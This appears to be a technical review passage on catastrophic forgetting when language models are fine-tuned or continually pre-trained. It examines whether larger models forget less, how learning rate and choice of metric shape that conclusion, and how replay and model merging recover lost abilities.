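If sensitivity causes most forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, gentler training should prevent much of it without a larger model. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* compares two combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to choose and call software tools.

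| Setting | Tool use | Average of six old tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| Learning rate 0.00005, batches of 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, tool use, but 9.27 points higher on the old abilities. A developer who measured only tool use would have picked the harsher setting.

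Rofin and colleagues found the same pattern in four models with about a billion parameters each. Among copies with the same fine-tuning loss, those trained at higher learning rates had forgotten more. In OLMo-1B, they traced this to the effect of step length. As a step gets longer, the model's internal representations drift from the original roughly in proportion, but each increase in length adds less improvement on the new task. Suppose a step of length s causes s units of drift and lowers the new task's loss by s − s²/2. A step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, which is 2 units of drift per unit of improvement. A step of length 0.5 lowers it by 0.375, which is about 1.3 units of drift per unit of improvement.

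Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, once the learning rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. The distance the weights move isn't a reliable warning sign of forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* measured that distance in several ways and found no clear difference between settings that caused severe forgetting and settings that didn't.

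They also repeated their main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Again, harsh settings caused severe forgetting, and gentler ones gave similar gains with little or no forgetting. The next table shows the settings that gave each model the highest sum of new-task and old-test accuracy. The old tests here are a broader set of nine that includes safety.

| New task | 7B: points gained | 7B: points lost on old tests | 14B: points gained | 14B: points lost on old tests |
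|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 5.3 |

The larger model lost fewer points on all three tasks, and on chemistry and tool use both models were trained with the same learning rate and batch size. But the larger model started with higher scores, so it had less to learn. For each point gained, it lost slightly more than the smaller model on chemistry, about twice as much on tool use, and less on the bar exam. This is at most weak evidence for a benefit from size. Choosing a gentler setting for the 7-billion-parameter model made a much bigger difference.

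The bar exam results also show that careful tuning doesn't always prevent forgetting. Limiting the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on the old tests to 2 points cut its gain on the exam from 23.3 points to 7.3. The training set had only about 1,500 questions with explanations, so a lack of storage capacity is unlikely to explain the forgetting.

### How one learning rate can create or hide a size effect

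Many comparisons of model sizes use the same learning rate for every model. This may be unfair because the highest rate a model can tolerate often falls as size increases, as it did in Liu and Niehues' translation experiments.

Suppose two models are equally robust when each trains at its own highest safe rate, which is 0.0001 for the small one and 0.00005 for the large one. Suppose also that the distance the weights move is proportional to the learning rate, as Springer and colleagues roughly found. By the approximation above, forgetting then grows with the square of the rate. If both models train at 0.00005, the small one is at half its limit and forgets only a quarter as much as the large one, so the large model looks fragile. If a cautious developer instead trains the small model at 0.0001 and the large one at 0.00002, the large model forgets only 16 per cent as much as the small one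 and looks robust. A shared rate could also hide a real benefit from size, if it damaged the large model enough to cancel that benefit.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* shows how much the settings can matter for two Llama models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on general-knowledge questions or on following instructions, then measured the change on five other tests. They took their harsh settings from earlier work by another group.

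| New task | Settings | Change on old tests, 8B | Change on old tests, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Harsh | −33.0 | −24.0 |
| General knowledge | Gentle | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| Following instructions | Harsh | −25.9 | −20.8 |
| Following instructions | Gentle | −1.6 | −3.9 |

With harsh settings, the larger model lost more points than the smaller one, even though its learning rate was half as high. With gentle settings, it lost fewer, so a researcher who tried only one kind of setting could have concluded that size helps or that it hurts, depending on which they chose. The gentle settings don't prove that size helps, because the larger model's learning rate was again lower, at a half or a quarter of the smaller one's.

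This problem affects evidence on both sides. Learning rate may have made the largest models look fragile in Riemer and colleagues' experiments and robust in Bethune and colleagues'. It would be fairer to try a range of learning rates at every model size and plot the best trade-off curve for each size. Shenfeld and colleagues and Ramasesh and colleagues both did this but reached opposite conclusions about size, so learning rate can't account for all the disagreement.

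Trying many settings takes a lot of compute, mainly because each one must be tested on a long list of old abilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* suggests a shorter search that starts with small batches, lowers the learning rate whenever a model loses more than 2 points on tests of old abilities, and raises it otherwise. On Qwen2.5-7B, this took 4 runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, and came within 3 points of the best combined score on the bar exam.

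## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Researchers can agree on every score in an experiment and still disagree about which model forgot more, because they can measure forgetting in different ways. They can report the fall in accuracy in points, as a share of the original score, or as a share of how far the original score was above chance.

### One pair of results, two rankings

Suppose a small model and a large one take a test with four options per question, so that guessing scores 25 per cent. After fine-tuning, the small model's score falls from 40 to 35 per cent and the large model's from 70 to 60.

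| Measure | Small model | Large model | Which looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 5 | 10 | Small |
| Share of original score lost | 12.5% | 14.3% | Small |
| Share of margin above guessing lost | 33% (5 of 15) | 22% (10 of 45) | Large |

The last measure leaves out the 25 points a model would score by chance. The small model started only 15 points above chance, and it lost a third of those points.

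Real results can reverse in a similar way. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, with the harsh settings for instruction following, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost more points on the old tests than the 1-billion-parameter model, but a slightly smaller share of its original score (43.6 per cent against 45.5).

### Larger models that fell to the same floor

The main early finding that larger language models forget more depends heavily on how forgetting is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied two families of multilingual instruction-tuned models, BLOOMZ (1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters) and mT0 (1.2 and 3.7 billion). They trained each model on five writing tasks in a row, without reusing data from earlier tasks. The tasks were simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking the question that a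 passage answers, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines under constraints such as a required keyword.

After each task, the researchers tested the models on general knowledge (MMLU, a large set of exam questions), reasoning and reading comprehension. For each test, they calculated

forgetting = average over the five stages of (initial score − score after that stage) / initial score

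They then averaged the results within each group of tests. The table gives scores before the first task and after the last, with this measure of forgetting in brackets.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 (9.5%) | 47.4 → 42.0 (6.7%) | 36.8 → 27.3 (18.0%) |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 (10.7%) | 48.3 → 45.0 (6.5%) | 42.7 → 30.1 (24.3%) |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 (14.6%) | 56.2 → 47.0 (11.1%) | 48.3 → 31.4 (27.6%) |
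| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 (18.4%) | 59.2 → 49.2 (13.6%) | 48.8 → 33.1 (26.8%) |
| mT0 1.2B | 26.8 → 22.5 (9.2%) | 45.4 → 40.2 (7.8%) | 35.1 → 29.5 (17.5%) |
| mT0 3.7B | 31.0 → 20.1 (20.2%) | 48.6 → 38.4 (16.7%) | 41.1 → 30.5 (28.4%) |

On MMLU, the knowledge test, forgetting rises steadily with size in both families. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and every model finished close to or below that. The smallest BLOOMZ model started only 2 points above 25 and the largest 8 points above. If all four BLOOMZ models had finished at exactly 25, they would have lost 8, 13, 17 and 24 per cent of their original scores, in order of size. Measured forgetting would then grow with size even though every model had lost everything the test could detect.

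Luo and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, noting that larger models started higher but finished at similar scores. A common floor therefore explains the knowledge results at least as well as greater fragility in larger models does. The results are still poor evidence that size protects knowledge, since the largest model had the most to keep and kept hardly any of it. The experiment can't show which model would have lost its knowledge first under gentler training.

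The reading scores stayed further above guessing, so they are more informative. These questions also have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The BLOOMZ models, from smallest to largest, lost 81, 71, 73 and 66 per cent of their margin above that level, which slightly favours the larger ones. The reasoning tests have between two and five options, and guessing would score about 37 per cent on average. The models lost about 50, 29, 47 and 44 per cent of their margin above that average, with no clear trend.

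The larger mT0 model did worse than the smaller one on every measure. It lost 66 per cent of its margin in reading, compared with 55 per cent for the smaller model, and also did worse in reasoning. A floor effect can't explain these results. The larger model's final knowledge score of 20.1 was well below what guessing would give, so it may have developed a bias, such as favouring one option, in addition to any loss of knowledge.

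Luo and colleagues also compared two models of the same size, which separates the effect of a high starting score from that of size. The models were the 7.1-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM and BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. BLOOM's reading score fell from 38.3 to 31.6, and BLOOMZ's fell from 48.8 to 33.1. BLOOMZ still finished with the higher score, but its measured forgetting was more than twice as high (26.8 per cent against 12.0).

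Starting scores don't fully explain how much a model's score drops, however. LLaMA and its instruction-tuned version Alpaca, both with 7 billion parameters, had similar starting scores on the knowledge test, 37.3 and 39.3. LLaMA fell to 24.1 and Alpaca only to 29.9, so Alpaca kept more of its starting score.

The training setup also limits what these results can show about size. Every BLOOMZ and mT0 model had the same learning rate, which may have been too high for the largest, and the tasks came in only one order. The models with about a billion parameters were trained on half as many processors, with the same number of examples per processor. That would have halved their batch size and doubled the number of weight updates, which could have made the small models forget more.

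### Counting answers one by one

A change in accuracy is a net figure. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) writes it as

change in points = 100 × (G − L) / N

where G is the number of wrong answers that became right, L is the number of right answers that became wrong, and N is the number of questions. A model that loses 15 answers in every 100 and gains 5 has the same net change as one that loses 10 and gains none. For users who relied on those answers, the first has forgotten more. The paper also separates L as a share of the whole test from L as a share of the answers that were right to begin with, and a comparison of model sizes can turn on that difference.

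Harmon and colleagues count gains and losses separately for this reason. Knowing one American president, they argue, doesn't make up for forgetting another. Their correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so if accuracy before training is a₀, the share of questions answered correctly by luck is (1 − a₀)/(k − 1). If accuracy after training is a₁, the share of answers expected to go from right to wrong through guessing alone is

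[(1 − a₀) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a₁)

Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the observed share. They also report the most a model could have forgotten, which is its original accuracy minus its lucky guesses.

Suppose that the large model in the earlier invented example lost 15 answers in every 100 and gained 5, while the small one lost 20 and gained 15. The large model was wrong on 30 questions at first, so about 10 of its 70 right answers were lucky guesses and it knew the other 60. Guessing would turn 4 right answers wrong, which leaves 11 forgotten. The small model was wrong on 60, so 20 of its 40 right answers were lucky guesses and it knew the other 20. Guessing accounts for 13 of its losses, which leaves 7 forgotten. The large model still forgot more answers (11 against 7), but a smaller share of what it knew (18 per cent against 35). Correcting for guessing doesn't settle whether to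 compare the number of forgotten answers or the share.

The next table gives the corrected results for Qwen2.5 models. Each cell shows the percentage of test questions the model forgot, the highest percentage it could have forgotten, and the first as a share of the second.

| Later training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 8.5 of 50.2 (17%) | 8.2 of 58.6 (14%) | 8.0 of 69.7 (11%) | 6.7 of 72.3 (9%) |
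| Instruction tuning of code models | 13.0 of 48.2 (27%) | 10.9 of 57.6 (19%) | 8.9 of 66.2 (13%) | 8.4 of 72.2 (12%) |
| Continued pre-training on code | 6.8 of 50.9 (13%) | 7.6 of 60.4 (13%) | 8.0 of 71.8 (11%) | 6.4 of 74.6 (9%) |
| Brief training on worked reasoning | not tested | 7.7 of 62.1 (12%) | 5.3 of 71.3 (7%) | 3.9 of 74.3 (5%) |

Forgetting falls with model size in every row when it is measured as a share of what the models originally knew. When it is measured in points, it still falls with size after instruction tuning and reasoning training, but after continued pre-training on code it rises up to 14 billion parameters and then drops. These results are much more favourable to large models than those of Luo and colleagues, although they don't show how much each model learned from the further training.

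Forgetting also varied by subject, which the totals don't show. After ordinary instruction tuning, the smallest model lost 7.0 points on common-sense questions and the largest lost 3.7. On a group of tests covering general facts, simple stories and counting objects, the four models lost 6.8, 15.0, 23.4 and 15.3 points, from smallest to largest. The larger models also lost a larger share of their original scores on these tests.

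The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, but a model may favour the same option each time it guesses. Fewer answers would then change by chance, and the correction would subtract too much. This would affect small models most, because they guess more often, and could make them look more robust than they are. The method also misses cases where a model has forgotten an answer but still guesses it correctly, which happens one time in four.

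Even a single model's result can depend on how the model is prompted. When Harmon and colleagues tested code models with a plain chat prompt, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. When asked who was president of the United States, a model might answer and then continue with code, and sometimes the answer was inside the code. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

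### A law about trained parameters

Some results that look like evidence about model size are about the number of parameters trained. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that forgetting increases with the number of parameters fine-tuned and the number of training steps. Every experiment started from the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and the rank of the LoRA addition varied from 8 to 256. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that range corresponds to between about 65,000 and 2.1 million trained parameters.

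This is easy to miss because the paper calls the rank-8 version the smallest model. Kalajdzievski deliberately kept the base model fixed, reasoning that models of different sizes can also differ in their pre-training data and methods, and that these differences could matter more than size. Bethune and colleagues also cite the single base model as a main difference from their own work.

Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how well the fine-tuned model predicted the tokens that the original model would have chosen on Wikipedia text. This is a cross-entropy loss with the original model's predictions in place of the real next tokens. It followed the loss on the new data closely:

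forgetting = s − c × (loss on the new data)

For OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, c was about 1.73, so reducing the loss on the new data by 0.1 nats went with about 0.17 nats more forgetting. For recent news articles, c was about 1.06. The straight line accounted for 95 and 97 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whatever the rank. Training more parameters increased forgetting mainly because it let the model learn more.

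Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping early or training fewer parameters can't prevent forgetting at a given level of performance on the new data. That doesn't rule out other remedies, such as the gentler settings in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. The law can't be used to predict whether a 70-billion-parameter model would follow the same line as a 7-billion-parameter one, but it is a good reason to compare models of different sizes only after they have learned equally well.

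Comparing a model's predictions before and after fine-tuning reveals changes that accuracy does not show. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 6,400 OpenOrca examples lowered its accuracy on ARC, a set of difficult science questions, only from 54.1 to 52.0 per cent, but changed its answers to 32.8 per cent of the questions. Not all of these changes are forgetting, since some replaced a wrong answer with a right one or with another wrong one. A comparison between sizes would also need to subtract each model's starting loss, because a model that is unsure of its own predictions has a positive loss against them even before fine-tuning.

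### Loss, multiple choice and free text

Loss on pre-training text is sensitive to small changes and does not level off at the score guessing would give, so it is well suited to fitting formulas. But *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) suggests that averaging may hide the forgetting of rarer information, because common tokens are predicted well in any case. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the probability of one token in every hundred from 0.5 to 0.005 and leaves the rest alone. The model can now rarely predict those tokens, but its average loss rises by only 0.046 nats. It would rise by the same amount if every token became about 4.5 per cent less probable, which few users would notice.

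The same rise in loss may also represent different amounts of damage at different model sizes. *Forgetting in Language Models* converts the rise into the amount of pre-training it undoes. A model scores 90 per cent if it ends up with the loss it would have had after 10 per cent less pre-training text. Suppose doubling the pre-training text lowers one model's loss by 0.1 nats and another's by 0.05. A rise of 0.05 nats then undoes about 29 per cent of the first model's pre-training text and half of the second's. There is a similar ambiguity in merging, where most of the fall in loss with size came from the floor and little from the tail.

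Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but they can miss severe damage. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6 on MMLU after fine-tuning on bar exam questions, almost the same as its original 71.8. On tests with written answers, it fell from 72.3 to 52.9 in mathematics, from 60.1 to 45.4 in programming and from 73.3 to 50.4 in following instructions. At the highest learning rate, scores on written answers fell by 20 to 49 points across the three fine-tuning tasks, while multiple-choice scores fell by 3 to 8. A comparison of model sizes that used only multiple-choice tests could therefore find little forgetting at any size and miss a large difference in how well the models write answers.

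Free-text answers are closest to how people use these models, but a low score on them can have many causes. A model may solve a problem and then put the answer in the wrong place, or translate a sentence into the wrong language, as Llama 3 did in Liu and Niehues's experiments. Those failures matter to users, but they may be much easier to repair than lost knowledge. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* proposes testing the same ability with fixed options and with free-text answers. If only the free-text answers get worse, the model probably still has the knowledge.

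### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would compare models at the same gain on the new task or, better, compare their whole trade-off curves. Training every model for the same number of steps doesn't equalise the gain, because larger models often learn faster. Stopping each model at its best result on the new data, as Bethune and colleagues did, doesn't either, since the models may then have learned different amounts. Equal gain is also different from equal final accuracy. If a small model starts at 30 per cent on the new task and a large one at 50, and both finish at 70, the small model has gained 40 points and the large one 20. Comparing models at equal gain is closer to a test of robustness, but a developer who needs a certain level of performance will care about the comparison at equal final accuracy.

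Each model size would also need its own learning rate and batch size, and researchers should consider old abilities as well as the new task when choosing them. In the chemistry experiments of *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, the settings with the best chemistry score gave the 7-billion-parameter model 2.2 more points in chemistry than the settings with the best combined score, but 7.1 fewer points on the old tests. If researchers tuned every size for the new task alone, a model could look fragile just because its highest score on that task happened to come from settings that do more damage to old abilities.

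This tuning doesn't require running every test at every setting. On the same model, most old abilities rose and fell together. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine on all three new tasks. Once the settings were fixed, the researchers could run the wider set to look for damage the three had missed.

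Every model should start well above chance on the tests of old abilities, so that its scores have room to fall. Researchers should report losses both in points and as a share of what each model knew, because existing studies differ in which they use. Thede and colleagues, who found no consistent effect of size, used proportional losses, while many other comparisons use points. Researchers would also need models with similar pre-training, ideally with the same amount of pre-training text per parameter.

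The chemistry trade-off curves of Shenfeld and colleagues come closest for language models that people use, but the researchers couldn't control the pre-training because the models were publicly released ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* controlled it, though mostly with models hundreds of times smaller.

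## Whether the advantage lasts through long continued pre-training

Most experiments on size give every model the same amount of new text. A model with 12 billion parameters then gets 1/75 as much new text per parameter as one with 160 million, and it may forget less for that reason alone. Continued pre-training is a better test than a short fine-tuning run because it can involve billions of new tokens.

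### Large models that received little new text

*A Deafening Silence* trained Pythia models, whose pre-training text is public, on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay. It measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and code. It chose each learning rate mainly by how well the model learned Korean, so the models differ in learning rate as well as size.

| Parameters | New tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Forgetting (nats) |
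|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 3.1 |
| 160M | 0.25 | 0.00003 | 1.45 |
| 410M | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.66 |
| 1.4B | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.47 |
| 6.9B | 0.006 | 0.00003 | 0.11 |
| 12B | 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.10 |

Forgetting falls steadily as the models grow, but so does the amount of new text per parameter. The researchers conclude that the largest models forgot little because they were trained on little new text for their size.

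Learning rate also explains part of the pattern. The smallest model forgot 3.1 nats at a rate of 0.0003, where it broke down, but less than half as much at 0.00003, the rate used for the two largest models. Qwen2.5-0.5B forgot 0.63 nats at 0.0001 but only 0.14 at 0.00003, while still learning 85 per cent as much Korean. The 0.14 nats is close to the 0.11 forgotten by a Pythia model more than ten times as large, although the two families split text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable.

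Two Pythia models were trained at the same learning rate on the same amount of mathematics and code. The 410-million-parameter model forgot 0.043 nats after mathematics and 0.080 after code, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model forgot 0.056 and 0.083. The larger model forgot slightly more even though it received less than a third as much new text per parameter. Over this range, neither greater size nor less new text per parameter gave any protection.

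To find out whether the largest models' forgetting was only delayed, the researchers extended the Korean runs to 160 million tokens.

| New tokens seen | Forgetting, 6.9B | Forgetting, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 80 million | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 120 million | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 160 million | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Forgetting rose at first and then levelled off, so these runs only weakly support the idea that it was delayed. The falling learning rate may have helped flatten the curves. The 12-billion-parameter model also trained at a third of its earlier rate.

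Even the extended runs were short for models of this size, at about 0.02 and 0.01 new tokens per parameter. The 410-million-parameter model had a much longer run relative to its size, with 400 million tokens of code, or about one new token per parameter. Its forgetting was 1.27 nats, compared with 0.32 nats in a run a tenth as long at the same peak learning rate. The 12-billion-parameter model would have needed 75 times as much text to reach one new token per parameter.

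### Tokens that the new text leaves out

*A Deafening Silence* traces much of the forgetting to one part of the model. In its last step, a language model compares its summary of the text so far, a vector h, with a stored vector wₜ for each token t in its vocabulary. These stored vectors are the output embeddings. The score of a token is h · wₜ, and the model converts the scores into probabilities pₜ. The gradient of the loss for each output embedding is

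(pₜ − 1) × h if t is the correct next token, or pₜ × h otherwise

Moving against this gradient pulls the correct token's embedding towards h and pushes all the others away. A token that never appears in the new text is always pushed away. Korean text contains few English words, so the embeddings of many English tokens drift in much the same direction, and the model becomes less likely to produce them.

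Each push is tiny, because the model already gives such a token a very low probability. But Adam, the optimizer used in these runs, rescales the gradients. When a weight's gradient always points the same way with size g, Adam moves the weight by about

η × g / (g + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, usually 0.00000001. With g = 0.00000005, which is typical for an output embedding, the step is 83 per cent of η. With g = 0.00001, typical elsewhere in the model, it is 99.9 per cent. A gradient 200 times smaller therefore produces almost as large a step.

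Raising ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone shrinks the first step to 0.05 per cent of η, which nearly stops the drift. This change removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, the exception being the smallest Pythia model at its highest learning rates. It did not reduce what the models learned, apart from some unstable runs of the 410-million-parameter model. It removed 60 per cent of the forgetting at 6.9 billion parameters and 65 per cent at 12 billion, so large models are subject to the same drift.

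In this explanation, an unused token's embedding drifts further when training takes more or larger steps, whatever the model's size. That fits the nearly equal forgetting of the two Pythia models trained at the same learning rate, but it doesn't obviously explain why the number of new tokens per parameter should matter.

The explanation also doesn't cover all forgetting. When the researchers fine-tuned models on English instructions, which use familiar vocabulary, most of the damage they could locate was in other layers. Training those layers more slowly reduced forgetting in both models tested, but it also reduced learning in one of them.

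### Separating the learning rate from the new data

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the scaling law for merging, studied much longer runs in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*. They pre-trained models with 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters on general web text, then continued training them on Knowledge-Pile, which has more knowledge-heavy text. All three models used the same peak learning rate.

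They compared each run with two others: one that stayed on the old text throughout, and one that trained on the new text from the start. During continued pre-training, the loss moves away from the first curve and towards the second. Their formula for the loss at any step is

L = L₀ + A × (S₁ + S₂)^(−α) − C₁R₁ − C₂R₂ + B × [1 − (1 + E × S₂)^(−β)]

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps of pre-training, and S₂ is the same sum for continued pre-training. R₁ and R₂ measure how much the learning rate has fallen in each phase. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, unrelated to those in earlier formulas.

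Everything before B describes how the loss would have developed if the model had stayed on the old text. More training and a lower learning rate both reduce that loss. Raising the rate again at the start of continued pre-training temporarily reverses the benefit of having lowered it. This may be why the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had forgotten 0.24 nats after 40 million tokens of its long run, when its learning rate was still high, but only 0.11 nats in a separate run that had finished lowering the rate by then. Testing midway through training can therefore make forgetting look worse than it will be at the end.

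The last term is the distribution shift, the rise in loss on the old text caused by the change of data. If B = 0.3, E = 100 and β = 0.5, then after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, S₂ is 0.2 and the shift is 0.3 × (1 − 21^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.23 nats. After 10,000 steps the shift is about 0.28 nats, so most of the damage comes early, much as it did in the extended Pythia runs.

At a constant learning rate, the shift was nearly the same in all three models, even though the smallest had received 16 times as many new tokens per parameter as the largest. This is evidence against the idea that size protects a model, and also against the idea that larger models are protected because they receive fewer new tokens per parameter. But the comparison covers only one pair of datasets, and the largest model is small by current standards.

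If the shift is the same at every size, a larger model's loss rises by as much as a smaller one's. Suppose a small model starts with a loss of 3.0 nats on general text and a large one with 2.5, and both rise by 0.2. The large model is still 0.5 nats better, but its loss has risen by 8 per cent and the small model's by 6.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues infer that larger models would be more vulnerable on general text and better at adapting to the new domain, but they haven't tested this at 7 or 70 billion parameters.

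This finding appears to contradict the fine-tuning law of Bethune and colleagues. One possible reason is that they evaluated each model at the point in training where it did best on the new domain, which a larger model may reach in fewer steps. In continued pre-training on a large body of text, models of every size usually train for the same number of steps, so an advantage that came from stopping sooner would disappear.

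According to Wang and colleagues, the loss on old text can rise during continued pre-training and eventually fall below its starting value if the original pre-training was short or the new text is similar to the old. After thorough pre-training, or with very different text, the loss never returns to its starting value. Large models often have less pre-training text per parameter, so they may be more likely to recover, but the study didn't compare recovery across model sizes.

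### Replay or a larger model

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* that developers could often add new data to a model without retraining it from scratch, which was the usual practice at the time. The team raised the learning rate again, lowered it over the course of training, and replayed some old text. The resulting models performed about as well on average as models trained from scratch on all the data.

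With 5 per cent replay, a 405-million-parameter model matched full retraining when it moved to another mostly English dataset. It needed 25 per cent replay when it moved to German. A 10-billion-parameter model also matched full retraining on the English data, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test it on German. Each run used at least 200 billion new tokens, or about 500 per parameter for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. With replay, even a small model can therefore train on a very large amount of new data without serious damage. Ibrahim and colleagues expected larger models to do better still, but they based this on earlier work, including a study of image networks by Ramasesh and colleagues.

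*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares replay with size more directly. Four models trained on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. The table gives the rise in English loss from the end of the English stage to the end of the German stage, and the average final loss across all three languages. "New tokens" in the table are the French and German ones.

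| Parameters | New tokens per parameter | Rise in English loss, no replay | Rise in English loss, 50% replay | Average final loss, no replay | Average final loss, 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99M | 2,000 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 3.23 | 2.65 |
| 560M | 360 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 2.90 | 2.29 |
| 1B | 180 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.08 |
| 6B | 35 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.47 | 0.97 |

This is the best evidence that the advantage of size can last. The 6-billion-parameter model's English loss rose by only 0.10 nats without replay, after training on 35 new tokens per parameter, thousands of times more than the largest Pythia model received. But the smaller models received far more new text per parameter. They had also trained on far more English per parameter, about 1,000 tokens for the smallest model and 18 for the largest, so the largest probably had more spare capacity.

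The largest model's English loss was 1.90 before it saw any French, compared with 3.00 for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of English. A sixfold increase in size normally brings a much smaller improvement, so something else may have differed between the two runs. Size helped less among the other three models, where an elevenfold increase, from 99 million to 1.1 billion parameters, cut the rise in English loss by about a third.

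With 50 per cent replay, the 560-million-parameter model reached a lower average loss than the 1-billion-parameter model without replay (2.29 against 2.50). The smaller model did better in English and French but worse in German, the newest language. Its English loss was already 2.55 before the French stage, compared with 3.30 for the same model without replay, probably because replay gave it extra training on English. Part of its lead therefore came from a lower starting loss rather than from less forgetting. The two models were closer in how much their English loss rose, at 0.57 nats for the smaller model with replay and 0.70 for the larger one without.

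In that comparison, 50 per cent replay improved retention about as much as doubling the model's size. In Bethune and colleagues' short fine-tuning runs, 1 per cent replay improved it as much as a sixfold increase in size. The experiments differ in many ways, but replay may help much less when the new training is long and the new text is in another language.

Replay and extra parameters both require more compute. Filling half of each batch with old text doubles the compute needed to train on each new token, about as much as doubling the model's size would. Filling a quarter adds a third. The researchers conclude that the first 25 per cent of replay is a better use of compute than a larger model, but that enlarging the model is better than going from 25 to 50 per cent. Their calculation covers only training. A smaller model also needs less compute to run afterwards, which favours replay for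 a model with many users.

### Adapting models to finance and medicine

A very large model can still lose abilities after training on relatively little new text. In *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging*, Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama 3 model on 20 billion tokens of company filings to the US financial regulator, mixed with a little general text. That is about 0.3 new tokens per parameter. The model became much better at classifying financial statements, but its scores fell on all four groups of general tests.

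The model's loss on general text, including code, mathematics and Wikipedia, went down at the same time, so by that measure it had forgotten nothing. Siriwardhana and colleagues suggest that it kept its general knowledge but lost some of its ability to use that knowledge, for example in following instructions. The study tested only one model size, so it can't show whether a smaller model would have lost more.

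Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text at a single learning rate. The smallest model received about 19 new tokens per parameter and the largest a little over one. After training, the researchers merged each model with its original version and found no catastrophic forgetting on general tests at any size.

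The larger models seem to have changed less. On medical prompts, the mix of tokens in their answers stayed closer to that of the original model. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, models that shifted less on the new task also forgot less. But smaller changes didn't reliably lead to better results. On a set of health conversations scored against doctors' criteria, only two models finished above their starting scores, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. The Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all finished lower. The set had only 180 conversations, most of them machine-translated, so small differences may be noise.

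Another language model judged the adapted models' answers against those of the original models. On this measure, the adapted models reached 90 per cent of their improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, but on medical exam questions they needed 3.5 billion. Doll and colleagues found that much of the early improvement was in style, so a developer who stops early may get a model that has learned medical style but not much medicine.

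### Merging back into the original model

Both projects used merging to recover lost abilities. The original model still has those abilities and the further-trained one has the new knowledge, so merging them may keep much of both. Siriwardhana and colleagues used TIES to merge their financial model with the original Llama. This recovered much of the loss on general tests but sacrificed some accuracy in financial classification. On questions about financial tables, the model clearly improved only after the merge, perhaps because answering them requires general reasoning as well as financial knowledge. The researchers work for Arcee, which develops the merging toolkit they used, and they tested only one merged model.

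Doll and colleagues merged their models with SLERP, using the same settings at every size. Their main results come from these merged models, so the lack of serious forgetting doesn't show that the training itself was harmless. Merging may have repaired damage from the training, and may have repaired more of it in the small models than in the large ones.

*A Deafening Silence* measures the trade-off in Qwen2.5-0.5B by training it on Korean with 1 per cent replay, then moving all its weights part of the way back towards their original values.

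| Distance moved back | Forgetting recovered | New learning lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 81.0% | 29.9% |

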